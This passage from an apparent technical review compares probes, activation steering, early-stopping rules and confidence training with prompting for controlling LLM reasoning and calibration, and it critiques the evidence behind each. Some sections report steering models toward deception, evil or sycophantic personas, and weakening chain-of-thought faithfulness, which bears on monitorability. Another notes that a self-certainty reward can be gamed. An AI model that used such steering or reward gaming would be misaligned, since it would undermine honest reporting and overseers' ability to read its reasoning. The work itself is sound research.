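Some competing methods also ran under tighter limits. The voting method cut each sampled trace off at 384 tokens, but the average step-by-step trace on MATH was 381.5 tokens long, so many traces probably ended before they reached an answer. This would explain why voting scored ten points lower than a single trace on MATH. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, several competing methods scored exactly 10.0%, which is impossible with one attempt at each problem. The researchers seem to have run them on a smaller sample, perhaps of 20 problems.

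State of Thought didn't reliably beat the step-by-step prompt where the prompt clearly worked. With Qwen2.5-14B, the prompt scored higher on GSM8K (94.4% against 91.8%), MATH (77.5% against 72.2%) and MBPP (66.0% against 62.8%). The competing methods also performed sensibly in a test on questions about images with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. State of Thought beat the best of them by 0.5 to 0.7 points on each of three benchmarks, a difference of one question per benchmark, since each had only 150 or 200 questions.

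State of Thought often produces shorter responses than the step-by-step prompt. On the five general-knowledge and reading benchmarks, Llama wrote an average of 75 tokens with it and 213 with the step-by-step prompt. On the quantitative benchmarks, the averages were nearly equal, at 256 and 272.

### Does the loop need an internal signal?

Gong and colleagues ran a test that nearly replaces the signal with a random number. They shuffled the four-number states among the earlier sentences, without changing any sentence's text or position, and let the controller choose as before. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 62.4% on GSM8K and from 60.0% to 38.5% on MATH, so the controller's choice depends on which state is paired with which sentence.

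But the shuffled version discards sentences almost at random, and losing a needed intermediate result clearly hurts. The test shows that a system which removes sentences should choose them well, but not that removing any sentences beats keeping them all. The ordinary step-by-step prompt keeps them all and scores 80.8% and 64.2%.

Other tests removed parts of the method, and some of the results are hard to interpret. On Mixtral-8x7B, five different removals, including the stopping rule, the entropy and the selection of sentences, gave exactly the same accuracy and token counts in all four groups of benchmarks. Different changes to a working system are very unlikely to produce identical results.

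In one variant, the controller used vectors that a separate encoder produced from each written sentence, instead of the hidden states. On Llama's quantitative benchmarks, this text-only version scored 59.0%, compared with 65.8% for the full method and an average of 53.2% for the top three competitors on each benchmark. It therefore kept nearly half of the full method's lead over that average. On logic and programming it kept about 40%. With Qwen, it fell below the top-three average in all four groups, by as much as 20.8 points. The hidden states may well add something, but part of the benefit on Llama came from organising the text and didn't require them.

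The paper argues mathematically that control based on the model's state can do at least as well as any fixed schedule, because the controller can always ignore the state. That is true, but it holds for any extra input. To show that such control does strictly better than methods that use only the prompt and the text, the paper assumes that the same text can go with different internal states that call for different actions. But a frozen model computes its hidden states from the text in its context, so the same context gives the same state. Hidden states may make the relevant information much easier to extract, but that is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

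### Stopping when attention settles

Reasoning models often keep going after they have found the answer. A simple remedy is to interrupt the trace, make the model give a provisional answer, and stop if the tokens of that answer have a high average probability. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* that this stops too early on hard problems, where models are overconfident, and too late on some easy ones. Their method, ASAG, also measures attention.

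Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. For a single head, the attention entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Here a is the attention weight that token i gives to token j, q is the number of recent tokens measured, and k is the number of tokens they can attend to. Each token adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, from 0 if all its attention is on one token to 1 if its attention is spread evenly. The software adds up the entropies of all heads in the last four layers and computes the relative change since the first checkpoint. For example, a fall from 400 to 340 is a change of −0.15.

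The checkpoints come whenever the model writes "Wait", which usually marks a change of approach. At the first one there is nothing to compare the entropy with, so only the answer's probability counts. After that, the rule is as follows:

| Attention entropy | Probability of provisional answer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Down by more than 10% | Above 0.95 | Stop and answer |
| Down by more than 10% | Below 0.95 | Continue, with the next-token probabilities tilted 5% towards the provisional answer |
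| Not down by 10% | Any | Continue, or insert a prompt to start afresh if the model attends more to its previous block of reasoning than to the current one |

One of these actions is to insert a prompt telling the model that its previous reasoning was wrong and that it should try a different approach. Internal signals determine when to use this prompt, much as Saxena and Upadhyay suggested for their sentences about confidence.

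On five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.5% without interruption. A prompt that set a token budget gave 70.5% with 69% as many tokens. Stopping on the answer's probability alone gave 73.4% and ASAG gave 75.1%, both with 64% as many tokens. ASAG beat the budget prompt by 3.3 to 6.8 points on the four models in the main comparison, and used fewer tokens on three of them. This supports the control claim against that kind of prompt. But Carlon and colleagues found that numerical budgets are a weak form of prompting for Qwen3 models, and Li and colleagues did not compare ASAG with a plain instruction to be concise.

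The lead over the simpler internal rule is smaller, at 1.2 to 2.6 points, and for Qwen3-4B most of it comes from three problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points of its score, and that score counts for a fifth of the average. The 16,000-token limit may also explain some of the improvement over uninterrupted reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged about 12,100 tokens on AIME without interruption, so some traces probably hit the limit before reaching an answer.

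It is also unclear how much the entropy itself contributes. Li and colleagues chose the 10% threshold after studying traces that reached the right answer. Over 70% of these had passed the threshold by the time a correct provisional answer first appeared. The analysis left out traces that ended in a wrong answer, even though a model can settle on a wrong answer too. The early-stopping results are more reassuring, since 96.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers after an early stop on MATH-500 were right.

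### Choosing steps

A system can also use a signal to choose between possible next steps. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor to estimate from the model's internals whether each reasoning step is true. They combined it with beam search, which keeps several partial traces at once. For example, a system that keeps two traces and considers three continuations of each scores six candidates, keeps the best two and repeats.

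The method outperformed both majority voting and a search guided by a separately trained model that grades reasoning steps, with gains on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense problems. Probes have shown weak results in choosing between finished answers to the same question, but that task is different. A probe applied to a finished trace has to summarise everything in it, whereas a step predictor can remove an error before later steps build on it. Beam search also compares many candidates at every step, which gives small differences in score more chances to affect the result.

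### Asking for help when a probe score is low

An accurate warning is useful only if the response to it helps. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested one possible response. When a "student" model's reasoning looks doubtful, the student asks a "teacher" model a question, gets an answer and rewrites the doubtful step. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model as the student and had the same information.

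The student drafts several questions. For each one, a probe compares the hidden states before and after the question and predicts, before the teacher answers, how often the student would go on to reach the right answer. These predictions were reasonably well calibrated. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the teacher the question with the highest prediction. In the more selective version, the system uses the probe only if a separate model that grades reasoning steps rates the current step as weak.

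This version intervened in 539 cases, and the model's usual answer was wrong in 277 of them (51.4%). Without a gate, on MATH-500, only 21.1% of interventions hit such cases. The gate therefore detected errors, but accuracy in the 539 cases rose by just 0.22 points because the intervention also made some right answers wrong. Averaged over all levels of confidence in the study, it raised the success rate by 7.4 points where the usual answer was wrong and lowered it by the same amount where that answer was right.

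The overall effect of any such intervention is

$$\text{net gain} = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

where p is the share of interventions that hit a wrong answer, g is the average gain in those cases, and l is the average loss in the others. With g and l both at 7.4, the system breaks even at p = 0.5. If 80% of the interventions had hit wrong answers, the same question-and-answer routine would have gained 4.4 points. A harmless routine would have gained 3.8 points even with the existing gate. When the probe alone decided, at fixed intervals, only 29.7% of interventions hit wrong answers and accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

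Some of the movement in both directions is probably chance. Luo and colleagues sorted the cases by a few sampled answers, and a model that happened to do badly on those would tend to do better on a second try without any help. This affects the net figure less, because the two kinds of movement largely cancel out. The researchers suggest that a question in the middle of the reasoning acts as a hint of doubt, so the model abandons right answers as well as wrong ones. In a rough classification by key phrases, the teachers confirmed the student's reasoning in about a quarter of their answers and corrected it in only 3–6%.

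### Rewarding a model for being certain

Training can build a signal into the model's weights, so that no extra software has to run when people use it. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for right answers, which requires an answer key. Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards self-certainty instead, the measure of how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform:

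$$R = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log\bigl(|V|\; p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr)$$

V is the vocabulary and |V| is its size. With only two tokens, an even probability split would score 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. On mathematics benchmarks, Intuitor matched training with an answer key, and its gains carried over better to programming.

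This reward is risky because it is connected to the truth only through the model's existing confidence. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the same wrong answer confidently six times and the right answer hesitantly twice. Intuitor would make the wrong answer more likely, whereas a reward for right answers would make it less likely. Training can also raise the reward by making the model's probabilities more extreme everywhere. Kim and Kim found that shuffling the sentences of a trace hardly changes how useful self-certainty is for choosing answers, so a higher score need not mean better logic.

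*No Free Lunch* (2025) tested self-certainty and related entropy-based rewards over longer training. Accuracy first rose to about the level reached with an answer key, then fell below its starting point. It also improved little in models that had already had instruction training. The early gains may come mostly from making a model commit to answers it already tends to give, which would leave little to gain afterward. If so, a developer needs some questions with known answers to tell when to stop training.

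### Teaching a model to state a probe's reading

Probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD), the method that Xi and colleagues built on their trivia probe, uses an internal signal in training without rewarding the model for raising it. The signal supplies the numbers for the model to learn, and the probe stays fixed. For Qwen3-14B, the procedure is:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
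2. The probe scores each trace from the hidden state just before the answer.
3. Software replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, at the end and wherever the trace mentions it. The reasoning and the answer stay the same, even if the answer is wrong.
4. Another language model checks that the wording still suits the new number. This removes traces that call an answer "definitely true" and then put the confidence at 35.
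5. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the same model, from before its reasoning training, on 10,000 of these traces. They give extra weight to the tokens of the final score.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer was Glasgow. The probe gave the trace a score of 0.665, so the training example keeps York as the answer but lowers the confidence to 66. Training on this example teaches the new model to be less confident in such cases, but not that the right answer is Glasgow.

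The table compares Probe-SD with other sources of confidence for Qwen3-14B. "Other questions" is the average over the three question sets not used in training.

| Source of confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original, rescaled with labels | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on share of samples right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
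| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe-SD, one score per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The improvement comes from the new confidence scores. Fine-tuning on traces with the original confidence left in kept the ECE on other questions at 0.522. In the last row, all the traces for a question have the same score, the average of its 20 probe readings. Sharing a score works slightly better than using separate ones, which fits the finding that the probe mainly detects whether the model can answer a question at all. The fine-tuned model is somewhat less well calibrated than the probe itself, which had an average ECE of 0.056 on these questions.

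The comparison with ConfTuner matters most for the claim that internal signals are the better control. ConfTuner trains the model's final confidence directly on whether its answers are right and uses no probe. Its ECE is almost as low as Probe-SD's, and it ranks answers better. Its result comes from a single training run, so the small difference in ECE may not replicate. Developers therefore seem able to achieve much of what Probe-SD does without a probe, using the labelled answers that the probe would also need.

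Probe-SD does have an advantage in consistency, which matters to anyone who reads the trace as well as the score. About 22% of responses also state a confidence during the reasoning. Among these, ConfTuner's final confidence differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD.

There is also some evidence that the probe's scores are easier for a student model to learn than sampled accuracy, the share of a question's samples that are right. Sampled accuracy estimates the original model's accuracy on a question more closely than the probe does, but the student trained on it did much worse. To find out why, Xi and colleagues made hybrid labels, which took the ranking of the traces from one source and the values from the other. The ECE on other questions was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and 0.233 with the ranking from sampled accuracy, so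 the ranking accounts for most of the difference. The researchers suggest that the probe's ranking reflects something already present in the hidden state, which the student can learn to recognise, whereas sampled accuracy also varies in ways that the student can only memorise question by question.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions. After training on MMLU, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.058 on the harder MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.127 for its original stated confidence and 0.089 for the probe. But like the probe, the fine-tuned version was still confident when the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options.

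Probe-SD needs no hidden states after training. The developer of a closed model could apply it, and customers would get better-calibrated confidence by asking for it in a prompt through an ordinary text interface.

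## Steering hidden states compared with prompting

Stopping a trace early or choosing among several leaves the model's computation as it was. Steering changes the computation itself, by altering hidden states while the model writes. The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest, such as responses with high and with low stated confidence.
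2. Run the model on both sets and store the hidden states at one layer.
3. Average the hidden states of each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the steering vector.
4. While the model writes a new response, add a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at that layer, usually at every token.

In symbols,

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, h is the original hidden state and α is the strength. If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 3), the steering vector is (1, −2). At a strength of 0.5, it turns a hidden state of (4, 4) into (4.5, 3). A negative strength pushes the model the other way.

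Cox and colleagues built their direction for early answers this way. Researchers can also use a probe's weights as the vector, or train the vector until the model produces the outputs they want. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) uses all three methods to look for a direction linked to correct reasoning.

The contrasting examples used to compute a steering vector often come from prompts. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) wrote five prompts to bring out each behaviour and five to bring out its opposite or a neutral response, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They no longer needed the prompts once they had the vector.

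### Strength and fluency

Steering strength is hard to set. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. As strength increased, the target behaviour first grew stronger and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. This is probably because a large addition produces hidden states unlike any the later layers received in training.

Across 50 behaviours, the measured separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation (−0.045) with how well steering worked, so a property that is easy to detect can still be hard to control.

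### Neurons linked to correct reasoning

AdaRAS, the method that Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) present in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, tries to make a model's answers more accurate. It steers individual neurons, the numbers that a layer computes on the way to updating a hidden state. The researchers sampled right and wrong traces for the same problems and scored each neuron by the difference between its average values:

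$$S = \bar{a}_{\text{right}} - \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The method considers only neurons whose average value is positive in correct traces and negative in incorrect ones, or the reverse, and selects the 50 with the largest differences between the two averages. A neuron that averages 0.3 in correct traces and −0.1 in incorrect ones has a difference of 0.4, so at a steering strength of 0.2, the software adds 0.08 to its value at every token. Before the model starts its answer, a separate classifier checks the neuron values that the question produces and turns steering on only if it predicts a wrong answer.

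The table compares AdaRAS with a step-by-step prompt on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Benchmark | Problems | Prompt alone | With AdaRAS | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 47.8% | 60.9% | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 40.9% | 54.5% | 3 |
| AIME, extended set | 150 | 47.3% | 52.7% | 8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88.3% | 89.1% | 10 |
| MBPP (programming) | 378 | 68.8% | 72.2% | 13 |

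Accuracy rose on all ten benchmarks in the study, so the effect is probably real, but the 13-point gains on the AIME competitions amount to three problems each. Steering random neurons led to three fewer problems solved on each competition, so the choice of neurons seems to matter, although differences this small could be partly due to chance.

Changing the prompt's wording had effects similar in size to those of steering. Without the phrase "Let's think step by step", the unsteered model solved two more problems on AIME 2025, and AdaRAS then gave no further improvement. On AIME 2024, the unsteered model solved four fewer problems without the phrase. Dong and colleagues also tried a prompt with three worked examples, but it did worse than the plain prompt on both competitions, so outperforming it is weak evidence that steering works better than prompting.

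The method of picking tokens mattered even more. In the main experiments, where the model always picked the most probable token, AdaRAS raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 63.6% to 77.3% on AIME 2025. With the random sampling that Qwen's developers recommend, the unsteered model already averaged 75.0% over four runs, and AdaRAS raised this to 76.1%. The gain on AIME 2024 was also about one point with sampling. Switching to random sampling could therefore give this model much of the improvement that AdaRAS did.

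### Steering toward faithful traces

In the tests by Gema and colleagues, prompts did little to make models disclose what influenced them, so faithfulness is a natural target for steering. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that faithfulness corresponds, to some extent, to linear directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models. Steering along these directions recovered monitorability at rates of up to 46%, with side effects below 5%. Vectors built from synthetic traces worked about as well as those built from the model's own traces.

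The 46% is a best case, and it doesn't measure how well an instruction would have done on the same questions. A follow-up, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), describes the result as an improvement in acknowledgment in the setting where the method was developed. A model that acknowledges cues more often is not necessarily more faithful, because it may also mention cues that didn't influence its answer.

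*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested steering Llama-3.1-8B along an "unfaithful" direction on 51 multiple-choice traces. At the highest strength, this changed 22% of the answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. Steering the opposite way changed 16%, fewer than the 20% for a random direction. The paper calls this weak causal evidence, and a changed answer doesn't show that the trace became more faithful.

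*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a clearer result, but for faithfulness to a source document, meaning whether a response keeps to what the document says. Steering Gemma-3-27B raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 examples. In a finer test on fewer examples, the effect collapsed at roughly twice the best steering strength.

### Making stated confidence match an internal estimate

Steering has produced larger improvements in calibration. Miao and Ungar (*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied three model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fitted one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked on new questions, but in Qwen2.5-7B the probes' weight vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below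 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but doesn't use it. The near-right angle between the two probes is limited support for this on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Probes with perpendicular weights can still give related readings, because the entries of a hidden state vary together. In Xi and colleagues' tests, stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, so it can be useful.

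The relationship between Miao and Ungar's separate mean-difference directions for confidence and accuracy depended on the prompt. Their cosine similarity was up to 0.26 when Qwen rated its confidence without solving the problem, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response. Steering confidence during such a combined response also lowered accuracy, so Miao and Ungar obtain the answer and the confidence in separate runs.

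To build the confidence vector, they asked each question with 11 different framings, meant to elicit anything from very low to very high confidence. They then compared high- and low-confidence responses to the same question, which keeps the difficulty of the questions out of the vector. Their method uses the vector as follows:

1. The accuracy probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates the chance of a right answer. This estimate becomes the target.
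2. Software looks up the strength that brings stated confidence to the target on average, using measurements from other questions.
3. The model states its confidence 50 times while the software steers at that strength, and the average is the final score.

For example, Mistral-7B's stated confidence on MATH mathematics problems averaged 64.7% without steering and 57.2% at a steering strength of −0.25. So if the probe estimates a 57% chance of success, the software steers at about −0.25.

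SteerConf, the prompting method in the comparison, uses cautious and confident wordings to get a model to state its confidence, then combines the results. The table gives each method's expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH.

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

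Steering reduced ECE by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, so it clearly beat SteerConf, the prompting method in the comparison. But SteerConf made Llama's calibration worse than simply asking for its confidence did, so it poorly represents good prompting. Steering also used labelled questions, and the comparison did not use these to rescale the stated confidence.

The contribution of steering is also unclear. The probe already produces a calibrated number in step 1, and the software could show it to the user without running the model another 50 times. The paper doesn't report the ECE of the probe's estimate on its own, so it's impossible to tell from the results whether steering preserves, improves or slightly degrades calibration. The results support reading an internal signal more strongly than they support steering. The probe also makes its estimate before the model answers, so the estimate can't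 distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

### Direct comparisons on style

Apart from the AdaRAS and confidence experiments, direct comparisons of steering and prompting mostly test tone, personality and format. They show how well each method controls a model in general, but a model that sounds cautious isn't necessarily well calibrated.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduce a benchmark called SteerEval, which sets targets at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broad aim is to express it at all, the next level is to express it through self-directed choice, and the most specific is to use the word "self-authored". A language model grades each response from 0 to 4 on how well it conveys the target (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

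$$\mathrm{HM} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Grades of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2, so a method can't make up for broken prose by conveying the target strongly.

On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.10 overall, or 3.12 when the prompt included three examples. The best steering method, RePS, which trains its vector on pairs of good and bad responses, scored 2.56. The mean-difference method scored 1.98 and the uncontrolled model 0.81. The table breaks these results down by level of detail and lists reasoning patterns separately because the overall scores exclude them.

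| Target and method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, personality and sentiment: prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Language, personality and sentiment: mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Language, personality and sentiment: RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Reasoning patterns: prompt | 3.08 | 3.52 | 3.17 |
| Reasoning patterns: mean difference | 2.04 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
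| Reasoning patterns: RePS | 2.69 | 1.90 | 1.13 |

For broad aims in language, personality and sentiment, even simple steering matched prompting overall, but it conveyed the target more strongly and followed instructions less well. For broad personality aims, the mean-difference method scored 3.16 for conveying the target and 3.28 for following instructions, compared with 2.57 and 3.83 for prompting.

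Simple steering almost never produced the exact features. This part of the test favours prompts, because a prompt can quote the required word, whereas a vector averaged over many examples has no obvious way to make that word appear. However, the steering methods, unlike the plain prompt, had 70 pairs of training responses for each target.

On reasoning patterns, steering scored lower than prompting even for the broad aims, and the gaps were wider on the other two models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt scored 3.43 and the best steering method 2.19. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 3.26 and 2.19. But these tests also largely concern style. One target is to reason deductively from stated premises, and one of its questions is how the model decides whether a board game move is allowed when the rules are ambiguous. The model response is that it relies strictly on the stated rules. The grader checks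 whether a response shows the intended pattern, not whether the reasoning leads to the right answer.

### Dispositions and personas

Bas and Novak found a similar split across 50 behaviours. The table gives the average score, out of 100, for how well Llama 3.1 8B displayed the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
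| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They attribute the split to the difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can make a model more agreeable, but it can't easily supply the details of Marie Curie's life. This fits the persona results, but knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because steering also often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters, which requires no special knowledge. SteerEval suggests that precise targets are hard to reach by steering, whatever their subject.

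Steered responses were much less coherent and relevant to the question than prompted ones. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 and about 80. These averages cover all trials. If they include the strongest settings, steering at its best strength would do less damage than they suggest.

In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering toward hallucination raised the hallucination score by over 60 points more than prompting did. A direction that makes a model less reliable is evidently easy to find, but they did not test whether steering the opposite way makes the model more reliable.

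### Steering that imitates a prompt

Steering may lose these comparisons because adding the same vector at every token is crude. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested this by measuring what a prompt does to the hidden states. They took a response that a model had written under an instruction and ran the model on that text twice, with the instruction and without it. The difference at each token i is the instruction's effect:

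$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

If prompts worked like ordinary steering, this difference would be the same at every token. In fact it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a method that sets the strength separately for each token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_i + b)\,z$$

The steering vector is z, and w and b are trained so that the steered hidden states match the prompted ones. If w·h + b is −0.4 at some token, the hidden state h stays the same. If it is 1.5, the software adds 1.5αz to h.

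The table shows how strongly three models displayed evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. The researchers adjusted each steering method so that its responses were as coherent as those from the prompt.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Imitation, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
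| Imitation, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation, strength set per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The best imitations matched or beat the prompt, so a poor result for the mean-difference method doesn't show that all steering must fail. Setting the steering strength separately for each token clearly helped when the method changed only one layer. When it changed all layers, a constant strength worked about as well, so most of the improvement came from training on prompted responses and intervening at every layer.

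Steering did not always match prompting on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with a prompt, 71.9% with the best steering method that imitated a prompt, and 30.8% with an earlier steering method based on mean differences. On three other models, the best imitation method came within four points of the prompt or beat it. Some instructions need details that a single vector doesn't carry, such as the number of sections to write.

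Combining a prompt with single-layer imitation worked better than using either alone. The four models followed between 83.2% and 93.1% of the instructions with both, compared with 61.8% to 85.7% with the prompt alone. Coherence fell slightly for most of the models.

However, the imitations depend on prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte trained them on responses to persona prompts, keeping only those where the prompt had worked. This filtering may explain how an imitation can outperform the prompt it learned from. It also means that if a developer can't write a prompt that makes a model reason reliably, this method would have no successful examples to learn from.

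### A prompt is an intervention on hidden states

A prompt affects a model's output only by changing its hidden states, so prompting is also an intervention on them. With a prompt, the model computes a different change for each layer and token based on the context, whereas ordinary steering repeats one change chosen by the researcher. Steering therefore has no automatic advantage from being internal, and a fixed vector is often less precise than a prompt.

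Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, make part of this connection mathematically exact. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from the tokens it can attend to. Suppose the earlier text has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, the last token of the question a weight of 1 and a value of 4, and an added prompt token a weight of 3 and a value of 6. The output is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 6}{2 + 1 + 3} = 4$$

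Without the prompt token, steering the last token to a weight of 4 and a value of 5.5 gives the same output, (2·1 + 4·5.5)/6 = 4. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition, some steering vector always produces such a match. The proof covers one attention head with a fixed context, not a whole model generating text freely. The vector also depends on the attending token's hidden state, and matching becomes harder as the prompt gets longer.

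If a prompt can guide a whole response from the beginning, briefly steering hidden states might do so too. Zhu and Zhu tested this by steering only one or five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. On four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, while reducing accuracy less on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Steering every token may therefore harm reasoning more than necessary.

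Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the behavior being controlled. Prompting did well at controlling sentiment and politeness, and at getting models to box the final answer to a mathematics problem. Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and over writing the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to box them fits this tendency, while an instruction to use plain text has to overcome it. The effect of steering on the format lasted through the reasoning to the final answer, long after the steering had stopped.

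## How internal signals are tested under distribution shift

Prompts and probes can both fail under distribution shift, because developers try them out on particular questions. But a probe can have thousands of fitted weights, which give it many more ways to pick up patterns that hold only in the training examples.

### What a fair test holds fixed

In the simplest test, researchers fit a probe on one dataset and try it on another. If the probe does worse, the shift may be the cause, but the new answers may also be harder to judge by any method. In a cleaner design, researchers keep the test questions the same and change the training data. For example, they fit one probe on trivia, another on science questions and a third on news summaries, then run all three on the same trivia answers. They also keep the language model, the type of probe and the number of training examples the same.

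A shift usually changes several things at once. Moving from trivia to news summaries changes the topic, the task, the length of the answers and usually what counts as a correct answer. Other tests change the language of the reasoning or the model that wrote it. A drop in the score doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

A probe's score on a new dataset should also be compared with three baselines. A probe fitted on that dataset's own training questions shows how well a probe can do without the shift. Sequence probability needs no training, so an old probe is worth using on the new data only if it does better. The model's stated confidence shows whether a prompt would work as well. Each probe should be fitted several times from different random starting points, because two probes fitted on the same data can differ by chance.

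*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers on probes published since 2024 and finds that no two used the same combination of datasets to test probes under distribution shift. It reports that 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, but its table seems to show six out of 13, or 46%, with the other seven testing two types. None tested all three types in the table. About 46% left out a strong baseline based on token probabilities, and 61% left out a simple probe on a middle layer.

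### Five distances from the training data

ProbeDrift, the benchmark that Stacey and colleagues built in response, uses six test datasets. Three have short answers, averaging about two words, and three have long ones, averaging about 37. The researchers fitted over 2,000 probes, nearly all on 1,800 examples each. When the test set is TriviaQA, the training examples come from these sources:

1. **In distribution:** TriviaQA itself.
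2. **Leave one out:** nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each, including both questions and summaries.
3. **One dataset, same task:** MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.
4. **Several datasets, different task:** three sets of summaries.
5. **One dataset, different task:** SamSum, a set of summarised conversations.

The measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Software discards the answers one at a time, starting with the one the probe trusts least, and tracks the average correctness of those that remain. The area A under this curve is larger if the bad answers go early. The ratio compares it with the areas for random and ideal orders:

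$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, and the probe ranks them, from least to most trusted, as wrong, right, wrong, right. As the software discards the least trusted answers one by one, the share of right answers goes from 1/2 to 2/3, 1/2 and 1, for an average of 0.67. Discarding both wrong answers first would give 0.79, and discarding at random would give 0.5 on average. The PRR is the probe's gain over random discarding divided by the ideal gain, which is 0.17/0.29, or about 0.57. A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so the two measures aren't interchangeable. Unlike AUROC, PRR works when answers can be partly correct. Stacey and colleagues mainly scored answers with AlignScore, in which a separate model rates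 how well an answer agrees with a reference.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a small neural network that reads the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

| Training data for the probe | Short answers: probe | Short answers: sequence probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
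| Leave one out | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
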